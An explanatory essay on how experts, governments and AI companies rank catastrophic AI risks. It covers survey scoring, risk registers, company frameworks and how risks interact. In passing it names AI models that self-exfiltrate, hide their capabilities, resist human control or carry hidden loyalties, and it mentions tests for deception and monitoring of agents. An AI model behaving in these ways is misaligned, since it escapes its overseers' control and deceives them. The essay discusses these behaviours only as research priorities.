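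The experts agreed more about who should act. They held governments and developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for nearly every risk, and considered users and the general public most vulnerable. They assigned fairly little responsibility to companies that supply computing power and data, although limits on training and registers of chips would depend heavily on data centre owners. Some experts noted that data suppliers and chip suppliers have different responsibilities, which a single score can't show.

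### Ranking research instead of risks

A funder can pay for a particular piece of research, but not for a reduction in "power centralisation" itself. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, covers work at this more specific level. The team invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025.

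The researchers rated two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average ratings to get a "promise" score of up to 25. The highest-scoring area was forecasting which new abilities larger models will have (21.25), followed by testing whether AI can help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons (20.22). The rest of the top five were tests for deception, monitoring of AI agents and tests of hacking ability. Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm.

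The summary also counts eight areas as highly important but not tractable at $10 million over two years. (The corresponding table lists nine.) Most of them concern security, including these five:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Securing the supply chain | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Protecting weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
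| Isolated, confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Stopping models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 |

A tractability rating of 3 is neutral, so "not tractable" is too strong for some of the nine areas in the table. One of them, understanding how language models reason, is also among the 15 most promising.

These ratings and the case for security as the most tractable of the four sources of risk concern different work, so they need not conflict. Paying a few more people to maintain PHP costs far less than $10 million and helps quickly. Protecting a model's weights from a leading state needs new hardware and, by RAND's estimate, could take five years. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes lasting several years for this kind of work, which governments are well placed to fund.

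The survey provides little information about the other three risks. Its list included tests of whether AI can automate AI research and methods for preventing power concentration, but both received too few ratings to be scored. The list covered only technical work, so it left out diplomacy between the US and China. A missing score therefore isn't evidence that a field is unimportant. It may mean that few people knew enough to rate the field, which would be a sign of neglect.

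### The trouble with multiplying ratings

The promise score partly accounts for neglectedness, even though it lacks the three-factor formula's separate term for it. This is because the tractability question is about a fixed sum rather than a percentage increase. An extra $10 million might double a tiny field's funding but would hardly be noticeable in chip design. If the ratings measured real quantities, their product would be close to marginal value.

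The ratings measure how strongly people agree with a statement. Someone who strongly agrees that one area would prevent 200 deaths and that another would prevent human extinction might give both a 5. The importance statement also assumes that researchers solve the main problems, while the tractability statement requires only measurable advances, which may leave most of the problem unsolved. The tractability wording probably favours evaluations, since a new test of dangerous abilities is a visible result even if nobody knows how to remove the danger it finds.

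The order also depends on how the answers are numbered. Controlling access to models scores 4.75 × 2.75 = 13.06, just ahead of tamper-proof hardware with 3.57 × 3.57, or about 12.8. If O'Brien and colleagues had numbered the same five answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the scores would have been 6.56 and 6.60, and tamper-proof hardware would have ranked higher.

Larger reversals are possible if a step on one scale is worth more than a step on the other. Making evaluations harder to fool scores 3.80 for importance and 4.07 for tractability, which gives it a clear lead over access control, at 15.45 to 13.06. Suppose each extra point of importance means ten times as much harm prevented, while each extra point of tractability means twice as much progress. Then access control is worth more:

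10^(4.75 − 3.80) ÷ 2^(4.07 − 2.75) ≈ 8.9 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 3.6 times as much

Nobody knows the true size of the steps on the scoring scale. The published scores range only from 4.67 to 21.25, so the best area can appear at most about four and a half times as good as the worst, but even Kwa allows for a hundredfold range in tractability alone.

Small panels make the order even less reliable. Only three people rated the tests for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. If one of them had given tractability a 3 instead of a 5, the area would have fallen from second place to fourteenth. O'Brien and colleagues advise treating the results as a rough guide. Support for monitoring AI agents is more reliable, because nine people rated it and largely agreed. The seven people who rated data centre security disagreed sharply.

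### Are the probabilities too high?

People who answer a survey about AI risks may be more worried than those who ignore it. Of the 826 invited experts whose responses Saeri and colleagues could track, about 20% took part. Other participants nominated themselves through a public form. Suppose half of all experts put a risk at 30% and half put it at 5%, for an average of 17.5%. If 30% of the more worried half respond but only 10% of the other half do, the overall response rate is also 20%, but the average among respondents is nearly 24%.

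People often specialise in a danger because it worries them, and here each danger had its own specialists, so self-selection may have raised some risks by a larger proportion than others and distorted the ranking. That could partly explain why environmental harm, which had the smallest panel, had a 12% chance of catastrophe even after mitigation, the same as weapons and cyberattacks. The low financial threshold could also have contributed.

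Estimates from separate panels can also add up to a total that no expert would have chosen. Eighteen risks of at least 10% and six of at least 5% add up to at least 2.1, so under business as usual, on average at least two of the 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030. A single disaster could count towards several risks, and the total isn't the chance of at least one catastrophe, since the risks may be correlated. Still, an expert who saw this total might have wanted to lower some of the estimates.

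Forecasting tournaments are another way to estimate the risks. They often include superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in many fields. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They chose specialists anyway because generalists may not know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart. A superforecaster's record is also based mostly on questions that have already been settled, so it is weaker evidence of skill at predicting a catastrophe that has never happened.

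The tournament figures that Saeri and colleagues cite are much lower than their own, but they concern much larger disasters.

| Forecast | What would have to happen | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues' panel | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from a single risk | September 2030 | 12.8% to 21.5% for each of the five most severe risks |
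| Forecasting tournaments | A much larger catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths | 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | AI causes human extinction | End of the century | Roughly 3% |

Whether the first two rows conflict depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Going from a million deaths to 800 million, a tenth of humanity, is almost three tenfold steps. If each step makes a disaster about four times less likely, the panel's 21.5% becomes 0.35%, the top of the tournament range. To reach 0.01%, each step would have to make it about 14 times less likely. Nobody has enough data on AI disasters to say which rate is closer, so the tournaments can't show that the panel exaggerated. A high chance of a million deaths is compatible with a very low chance of 800 million.

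Saeri and colleagues also say that their figures agree with forecasting platforms within a factor of ten. That is a loose standard, since an estimate of 20% would agree with one of 2%. A difference that large could reasonably change whether a funder supports work on a risk.

The panel also gave its final answers in November 2025, before the break-in at Hugging Face, the PHP emergency and METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. These might have changed the ratings, though not necessarily upwards, since defenders also gained better AI tools in 2026.

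Each probability also depends on both how dangerous a development would be and how soon it might arrive. Suppose two experts agree that automated AI research would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it began. If one sees an 80% chance that it will begin early enough to cause one before September 2030, and the other sees a 20% chance, their answers will be 40% and 10%. The first expert would appear four times as worried in the survey, even though the two disagree only about timing.

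## How do governments and AI companies decide which risks come first?

Governments and AI companies have to set priorities before experts agree, so they use screening rules. Governments score each danger for likelihood and impact in national risk registers. AI companies choose which abilities of their models to test and what to do if a model crosses a threshold.

### The likelihood and impact grid

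The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment. It covers 95 risks and scenarios, from floods to terrorist attacks, and places most of them on a grid that scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The likelihood bands below come from the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), and the examples of impact come from the previous edition of the register, *National Risk Register* (2025).

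| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The likelihood of an accident or natural hazard is the chance that it happens at least once in five years. The period for deliberate attacks is two years, because those threats change faster. Officials estimate the likelihood of an attack by weighing the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of the target.

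The top impact score starts just above 1,000 deaths, so a disaster that kills 2,000 people scores the same as one that kills two million. Each step on the scale of deaths is about five times the one before, so a million deaths would score 9 if the steps continued.

Officials score one scenario for each risk, the "reasonable worst case", which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, they assume that up to half the population falls ill, and they give this a 5–25% chance within five years. The method keeps preparations affordable, but it can exclude most of the expected harm. Suppose an attack on the power grid has a 4% chance of killing 2,000 people and a 0.05% chance of killing a million. Planners would leave out the rarer version, which accounts for 500 of the 580 expected deaths.

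The scores can also change a lot when the risk itself hasn't. The 2025 edition gave the loss of drinking water the lowest impact score, but the 2026 edition gives it the highest because further analysis found much worse effects on essential services. If officials can misjudge a familiar risk by that much, their scores for a new technology would deserve even less trust.

### What a fixed horizon hides

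A hypothetical risk register written at the start of 2027 compares a dam collapse with an AI accident. Either would kill 50,000 people. The dam has a 1% chance of collapsing each year. The AI accident cannot happen before 2032, when it has a 30% chance of happening.

| | Dam collapse | AI accident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in 2027–2031 | 4.9% | 0% |
| Likelihood score | 3 | 1 |
| Chance in 2027–2032 | 5.9% | 30% |
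| Expected deaths by the end of 2032 | about 2,900 | 15,000 |

The dam ranks higher, although one more year would make the AI accident five times as bad. Suppose also that preventing the accident takes five years. Work then has to start in January 2027, when the accident still has the lowest likelihood score on the register. The score would rise to 5 only in an edition written in January 2028, a year after work had to start.

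Regular updates therefore help only if the remedy takes less time than the period the register covers. Five years is enough for most security work and many laws, but too short for a remedy as slow as nuclear missile inspections. The two-year period for deliberate attacks would give even less notice of an AI-enabled coup.

A five-year period starting in July 2026 includes the AI Futures Project's 2027 date for superhuman AI researchers, but not Thomas Kwa's median of 2032 for automating AI research. Toby Ord's forecast places about four-fifths of the probability after that period. Other bodies' rankings depend just as much on the period chosen. The World Economic Forum ranks harm from AI 30th in the short term and fifth over ten years, according to Atelier Horizons' *WEF global risks 2026 digest*, an unofficial summary.

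### How AI enters the UK register

The UK government separates acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which cause damage gradually over many years. It treats AI as a chronic risk and covers it in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025.

That document describes 26 risks without placing them on a grid, on the grounds that probabilities work less well for lasting problems that affect whole systems. It uses evidence reviews, workshops and scenarios instead. Several entries overlap with the four sources of AI risk. The one on dominant technology companies notes that two firms control 70–90% of the UK's cloud computing market, and that a few companies might one day threaten to leave unless governments cut taxes and regulation. The entry on AI warns that an arms race could make it harder for countries to agree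 on controlling misuse, but it doesn't discuss AI that automates AI research.

AI also affects the grid indirectly. Whenever officials update their assessment of an acute risk, they have to show how chronic risks such as AI make it worse. For example, AI can make cyberattacks faster and help less skilled attackers carry them out.

In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Jarvis (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the science and technology department keeps its own AI risk register, which includes them. The guide to the July edition still describes AI as a chronic risk. The government has also written five scenarios for AI in 2030 for departments to use in long-term planning, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test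 policy*.

It makes sense for emergency planners to keep chronic risks separate, because emergency services cannot respond to an arms race. But without a shared scale, nobody can compare rivalry or concentrated power with a flood, and chronic risks have no score that would prompt anyone to act.

### RAND's assessment for the US government

A US law passed in December 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security to report on threats to human civilisation. The report must include expert estimates of the risk over the next 30 years and a forecast of whether it will rise or fall over the next ten.

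RAND carried out the assessment. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, covered six hazards, four of which appear here.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Change over ten years | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | None expected | Clear geological record, with gaps |
| Large asteroid or comet | Once in about 10 million years | Steady or falling | Geological record and telescopes |
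| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Rising | Direct effects well understood |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The supervolcano figure works out to about 0.2% over 30 years. RAND gave no such figure for AI, and doubted that even a structured survey of experts would produce a trustworthy one. It asked the same questions about each of the six hazards: how it could unfold, what it would do, what could reduce it and how good the evidence is. RAND declined to rank the hazards by multiplying probability by harm, because asteroids and AI arise from such different processes, and the evidence on them is so different, that comparing their probabilities would "submerge more information than it would reveal".

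This approach avoids false precision and shows where people could intervene. For AI, the options include human oversight of important decisions, the ability to withdraw a faulty system, and a pause in development until safety rules are in place. But an official can't use the approach to decide whether the next million dollars should go to AI or to pandemics.

The evidence ratings are easy to misuse, and Willis and colleagues warn that low confidence in an estimate doesn't mean the probability is low. They recommend research where uncertainty can be reduced, detailed plans where the evidence is adequate, and flexible strategies where the uncertainty will remain. Waiting for better evidence about supervolcanoes adds little risk because the danger hardly changes from one decade to the next, but better evidence about AI might come too late to start useful work.

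The law requires a new report only every ten years, so the next is due in December 2033, after both the AI Futures Project's date and Kwa's median. RAND's later *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American experts to find the most promising laws and policies against AI catastrophes. It is closer to a study of tractability than to an update of the 2024 assessment.

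### How AI companies choose what to track

AI companies start from what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks an ability closely only if the harm it could cause passes five tests:

- Plausible: there is a believable route from the ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests of the model can show how close it is to making the harm possible.
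- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could do the same thing at the same scale or cost without advanced AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can undo it.

OpenAI decided that three areas met the criteria for tracking under its Preparedness Framework: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It listed several others for further research, including a model's ability to copy itself and to hide what it can do. It stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and left it to other policies.

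Anthropic's 2025 policy set thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automating AI research, and kept cyberattacks under review. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covered all three, as well as harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control. Chin reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found agreement on three kinds of threat: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour.

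The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, names four "systemic risks". They are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Chin lists the features that the code uses to select risks:

- They are specific to advanced capabilities.
- Their impact is significant.
- They develop quickly.
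- They compound or set off further harms.
- They are difficult or impossible to reverse.
- Their impact is asymmetric, so that a few people or events can affect very many.

Whether manipulation counts as a priority depends on the tests used. The EU and Google DeepMind included it, while OpenAI removed persuasion, a closely related risk. Manipulation can be widespread and hard to reverse, which are reasons to include it under the EU's criteria. But it usually works slowly, and people have always done it without AI, so it fits OpenAI's last two tests poorly.

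### The four risks under OpenAI's tests

OpenAI tracks the first two risks in this table. The other two columns apply its tests to risks that it doesn't track.

| Test | Self-improvement | Hacking ability | Great-power competition | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible and severe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable in a model | Partly | Yes | No | Only parts of it |
| Net new | Yes | Yes, in scale and cost | No | Partly |
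| Instantaneous or irremediable | Possibly irremediable | Often instantaneous | Only if it leads to war | Possibly irremediable |

AI self-improvement meets the criteria, though it is harder to measure than it appears in the table. Scores on research tasks measure what a model can do, but the speed of progress also depends on chips, staff and how a company uses its models.

Companies can test for only half of the security gap. They can check whether a model finds and exploits software flaws, but they can't learn from testing a model whether the PHP team has enough staff to fix them. Company policies also cover the theft of model weights, mainly as something to prevent once a model becomes dangerous. The levels of protection they require serve much the same purpose as RAND's security levels.

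Great-power competition doesn't meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk. Rivalry between states is much older than AI, it does most of its harm through other risks, and no test of a model could reveal what officials in Beijing or Washington fear. OpenAI's framework does treat competition as a possible reason to relax its requirements, which the company may do if a rival developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

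Power concentration comes closer to meeting the five criteria. It could be severe and permanent, and an army that needs no human soldiers would be new. The main obstacle is measurement, because the same model is far more dangerous if five people control it than if five million can use it. Auditors can still measure parts of the risk by testing a model for hidden loyalties or checking whether it would help with a coup. A company could add either test to its framework without changing the criteria.

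Concentration of power should rank high under the EU's criteria because it is asymmetric and hard to reverse. It isn't one of the code's four named risks, partly because the code covers dangers that come from a model rather than from who owns it. Under the code, companies should also look for other systemic risks, so they could include this one voluntarily.

### Should the rules cover only what companies can measure?

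The best defence of narrow rules is that companies can act on them. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. Its staff couldn't have acted on a rule about "rising international tension", since a company can fix its own model but can't end the rivalry between the US and China. A long list of vague dangers might also weaken a framework, because managers would get used to ignoring the warnings.

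Critics reply that companies end up studying whatever is easiest to test. Casheekar and Mallah (2025) argue that current methods often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions about which risks matter most. They propose adapting probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors would trace many routes from an AI system to harm, including indirect ones, and estimate a range of likelihood and severity for each. This would reveal neglected risks, but assessors would still lack data, which is the reason RAND avoided such estimates for AI.

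The break-in at Hugging Face supports the critics. The agents worked together, so testing one agent alone would have missed much of the danger. Tests of individual models can also miss gradual changes. Ten models in a row could each stay below every threshold while the company that built them became indispensable to the government.

Companies also have a conflict of interest, because they gain commercially from showing that a model is safe to release but have little reason to declare their own growing power a danger. Outside bodies would be better placed to set thresholds for that power. For example, they could use Epoch AI's estimates to require a review if one developer's share of the five largest American developers' total computing power rose from the current 28% to 50%. Any such figure would be partly arbitrary, as OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths is, but it would give a regulator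 a reason to act before the damage was done.

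## What does ranking the risks one by one leave out?

Expert panels, risk registers and company thresholds all score risks one at a time, which leaves out how the risks interact. Risks overlap, one can increase another, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Chin notes that work on AI risk often neglects second-order effects, such as the political instability that might follow mass unemployment.

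### How three risks of 10% combine

If three independent risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of escaping all three is 0.9³, or 72.9%, so the total risk is 27.1%. Removing one risk entirely lowers the total to 19%, a drop of 8.1 percentage points.

Now suppose that easing competition between countries would halve all three risks. The total would fall to 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%, a drop of 12.8 percentage points. Competition harms nobody directly in this example, so it might not appear on a list of dangers, yet easing it lowers the total more than eliminating any one of the three risks would.

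Toby Ord measured the effect of war between great powers in the same way in *The Precipice*, by imagining a world without it. In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he cautions that these reductions in risk overlap, so they don't have to add up to the total. In the example, the separate reductions from easing competition and removing one risk add up to 20.9 points, but doing both reduces the total risk by about 17.4 points, because competition was responsible for half of the risk that the second project removes.

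Large risks add another complication, because the chances of surviving them multiply. Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths give the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%). When the researchers asked volunteers to divide a budget among several such risks, the volunteers spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the deadliest. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers whole budgets, each labelled with its effect on the total risk.

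The effect is modest for smaller risks. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the first is worth 10% more than an equal improvement to the second. With the Delphi panel's figures for the four sources of AI risk, the difference would be about 6% at most, far less than the uncertainty in those figures.

### When one cause drives several risks

In the example so far, the three risks were independent. In the next table, each risk is still 10%, and only the relationship between them changes. In the "partly correlated" row, self-improvement is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each risk is 18% if self-improvement is fast and 2% if it is slow.

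| Relationship between the risks | Total risk | Saved by removing one | Saved by halving all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 30% | 10 points | 15 points |
| Independent | 27.1% | 8.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Partly correlated | 25.4% | 7.0 points | 11.6 points |
| They always happen together | 10% | 0 points | 5 points |

Correlation between the risks lowers the total risk because the catastrophes cluster in the same scenarios. It also makes fixing a single risk less valuable, since another catastrophe may happen anyway, and makes work on the shared cause more valuable. In the partly correlated case, ensuring that AI self-improvement is slow would cut the total risk from 25.4% to 5.9%.

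*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a reason to expect this kind of correlation. People who want the US to race for superintelligence assume that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. That probably requires a very rapid jump in capability, because rivals could match or stop a gradual rise. But developers are also most likely to lose control during a rapid jump, and the prospect of one gives a rival the strongest reason to attack first. To win, a country would therefore have to avoid war, loss of control and a takeover at home. If it had an 80% chance of avoiding each, its chance of avoiding all three would be only 51%.

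Ord is wary of arguments that depend on several things going wrong at once. Two independent events with a 1% chance each will coincide one time in 10,000, so a "double catastrophe" adds little risk unless one event makes the other much more likely. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, points out that extra details make a story feel more believable even though they make it less probable. For example, competition might lead a company to neglect security, a rival might then steal its best model, the theft might wipe out the company's lead, and the company might drop its precautions to get ahead again. If each of the four steps has a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole story has about a 6% chance.

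### How strong are the links among the four?

The link from competition to weak security has the best evidence. Anthropic delayed training for six weeks mainly to improve the protection of its model weights and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Improving security takes time, and competition makes delay harder. *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatories, also lists developing security measures among the reasons the world may need more time.

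Anthropic still accepted the delay, so companies don't always give in to competitive pressure. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that competitors have a reason to scrutinise each other's systems, and that customers may prefer safer products if they can tell which ones are safer.

A thief who steals a model narrows the owner's lead, though the thief still needs chips to run it and skill to improve it. The claim that a narrower lead makes the race more dangerous rests mostly on theory, and its only experimental support is the small game between volunteers. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, halving a lead from 0.2 to 0.1 at an enmity of 0.5 raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. Forethought thinks that better security would probably reduce racing, because it protects the lead.

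There is even less evidence that self-improvement widens a lead. METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but a rival with similar models might get a similar boost. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which the first project to build such AI decides what happens next for the world. It calls this speculative and says the likelihood depends on how fast, large and concentrated the explosion in capabilities is.

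The last link, from a wide lead to concentrated power, is nearly all conjecture, because nobody has ever had such a lead. Katzke and Futerman argue that if an AI system could overpower other countries, the few people controlling it could also overpower the rest of their own country. This is hard to dispute if the system is that strong, but the argument has little bearing on a seven-month lead.

Experts can disagree even about whether reducing one risk raises or lowers another. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is driving companies to cut corners and could end in accidents, misuse or war. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before advanced AI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other. If Kreps is right, slowing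 development could raise the risk of war while lowering the risk of losing control of AI.

### Remedies that make another risk worse

A company that hides its work from thieves also hides it from the public and legislators. The same problem has hampered arms control. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that inspectors must see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security.

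One response is to give more people access while still controlling what information gets out. Amodei's plan would do this inside companies by giving evaluators employee-like access. For treaties, Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping large training centres separate from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors can visit the training centres without learning about the military systems. Neither idea fully removes the conflict, because every evaluator is another person a spy could recruit, and outsiders still have to trust a redacted report.

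Putting all Western AI development into one project would end most racing between Western companies, though teams inside it could still compete. Forethought is unsure whether it would ease the race with China. Pooling chips might give the US a longer lead and more room to slow down later, but bureaucracy could cancel out that gain, and China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan.

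It is also unclear how merging projects would affect security. If five separate projects each have a 10% chance of having their model stolen, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 41%. A merged project would be safer even if being a more attractive target tripled its risk to 30%, but not if the risk rose to 50%.

Supporters of a merger can reply that good design would limit the concentration of power. Besides the outside oversight and shared access mentioned above, the law could bar the project from political lobbying. Forethought answers that a powerful project might later ignore such policies, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that merging would do more harm than good. *AI centralization and the One Ring* likewise argues that having several projects could remove quite a lot of the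 worry.

Publishing a model's weights prevents a few companies from keeping its abilities to themselves, but it also gives those abilities to criminals, and nobody can recall the copies. The usual reply is to give different groups different levels of access, as Forethought proposes. 80,000 Hours adds that wider access could help people defend themselves, if developers can make the safeguards strong enough. Someone still has to decide whom to trust with more access, which gives them power over others.

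If only the US pauses AI development, China may catch up. Lifland still wants a pause, and argues that pausing alone would show China that the US is serious about a deal. He adds that if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

The risk in this plan depends on how much each side has to lose. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. In their illustration, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Where p is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is the better choice if:

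10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p)

That is true whenever p is above 11%, so even weak verification could be enough. But the payoffs are invented, and they assume that racing is terrible for everyone. If racing alone were worth 9 and both racing were worth 5, each country would still prefer joint restraint, but it would need to be 83% sure that the other would show restraint too.

### Why the answer is often a portfolio

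A small donor can reasonably have a single top priority. A government usually can't, because it spends enough to run into diminishing returns.

If two equally tractable risks contribute 12 and 8 points to the total, and each already receives $10 million, the larger risk should get all of the next $5 million. On the logarithmic curve from earlier sections, the value of the next dollar is proportional to points divided by spending, so that value is equal for both risks once spending on the larger one reaches $15 million (12 ÷ 15 = 8 ÷ 10). After that, every extra $5 million should be split, with $3 million going to the larger risk and $2 million to the smaller. A donor with $1 million should therefore fund only the larger risk. But if ten such donors act without consulting each other, they will give it all $10 million, when the best split is $8 million for the larger risk and $2 million for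 the smaller.

Continuing in this way leads to a rule that Ord states in *The Precipice*. If risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should divide its effort in proportion to each risk's share of the total risk. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that the book doesn't justify this rule, and that what seems to be its original source, an article by Cotton-Barratt, offers it only as a conjecture. The rule does follow from the logarithmic curve, though it is only as reliable as the curve. The critique's more serious objection is that the rule ignores differences in tractability, even where there are good reasons to think they exist. If the smaller risk in the example were twice as tractable, it should eventually receive 57% of the money instead of 40%.

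Uncertainty about when AI will arrive does not by itself justify splitting a budget. If returns never diminished, a funder should still put everything into the project with the highest expected value. Splitting makes sense when returns do diminish, or when a little work now, such as starting a register of AI chips, keeps an option open. It also makes sense when the estimates are as close as those from Cotton-Barratt's two models, where early work was worth more in one and late work in the other.

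People also have different options, since a PHP developer and a diplomat who negotiates with Beijing can rarely do each other's work. Ord thinks some opportunities are a hundred times better than others, so someone with an unusually good opening in a lower-ranked field should probably take it. He suggests looking at how the world divides its attention and asking what small change would improve that division.

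He also calls risk factors a dangerous idea, because almost anything can count as one. Better education might lower existential risk, for instance, but millions of people already work on it. Once indirect effects count, people can justify whatever they already wanted to do, and the work becomes too diffuse. A partial safeguard is to make them name the risk their work would reduce and estimate by how many points.

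Considering the risks as a portfolio can also reveal good projects that separate rankings miss. An audit that cut two risks by 2 points each could come second on both lists, behind specialised remedies that each cut one risk by 3 points, and still be the best use of the money. Rankings also can't include dangers nobody has thought of. *A critique of The Precipice* would therefore put some resources into general resilience, such as supplies of food, water and medicine that would survive a disaster. Such measures could help after many kinds of catastrophe, but they would do little against a permanent dictatorship.

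### Does the ranking survive different inputs?

Anyone who ranks the risks can test the ranking by replacing each uncertain input with a range. Here are invented figures for three projects that cost $10 million each. A project's expected saving is the points it saves if it works, multiplied by the chance that it works in time.

| Project | Points saved if it works | Chance of working in time (low / central / high) | Expected saving |
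|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | 1 | 70% / 80% / 90% | 0.7 / 0.8 / 0.9 |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | 2 | 15% / 30% / 45% | 0.3 / 0.6 / 0.9 |
| Verifying a treaty | 5 | 5% / 20% / 40% | 0.25 / 1.0 / 2.0 |

Treaty verification ranks first on the central estimates. It stays ahead of protecting weights only if its chance of working in time is above 16% (0.8 ÷ 5), so anyone who puts that chance at 15% should rank protecting weights above it. This threshold is more useful than the ranking because people can see from it which number to argue about. Verification ranks first in 18 of the 27 combinations of low, central and high chances.

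Counting combinations like this treats the three chances as unrelated, but they all depend partly on when advanced AI arrives. If it comes early, all three projects are likely to be near their low figures, and protecting weights ranks first. If it comes late, verification ranks first by a wide margin. Testing whole scenarios is therefore better than changing one number at a time.

The test should also include the links between risks. If protecting weights also slowed the race by preserving the leader's lead, and this saved another half point, its expected saving would rise from 0.8 to 1.2, putting it ahead of verification. The evidence for that link is mostly theoretical, so a careful analyst would calculate the ranking with and without it.

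A ranking of risks depends on the choice of method as well as the numbers. The critics of *The Precipice* imagine two people who rank the risks differently. One puts AI first because it has the highest probability and may come without warning shots, while the other puts nuclear war first because it could happen sooner and would make other risks worse. Both can defend their answers with tests from the book, which doesn't explain how to combine those tests. People could limit this freedom by agreeing on a method and on ranges for the numbers before anyone calculates a result.

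Inputs also go out of date. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, nuclear war seemed like a "forgotten menace", but his later update describes an increased chance of it (Ord). Estimates of the risk from great-power rivalry may need to change for the same reason.

If a ranking depends on one input, a funder can calculate the value of knowing that input. The critics wanted *The Precipice* to include such calculations. In the example, suppose early and late AI are equally likely, and every project achieves its low figure if AI comes early and its high figure if it comes late. Without a forecast, a funder should pick verification, for an average saving of about 1.13 points. With a perfect forecast, the funder would protect weights in the early case and fund verification in the late one, for an average of 1.35. The forecast adds about 0.23 points, a fifth of what the $10 million project achieves, and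 a real forecast would add less.
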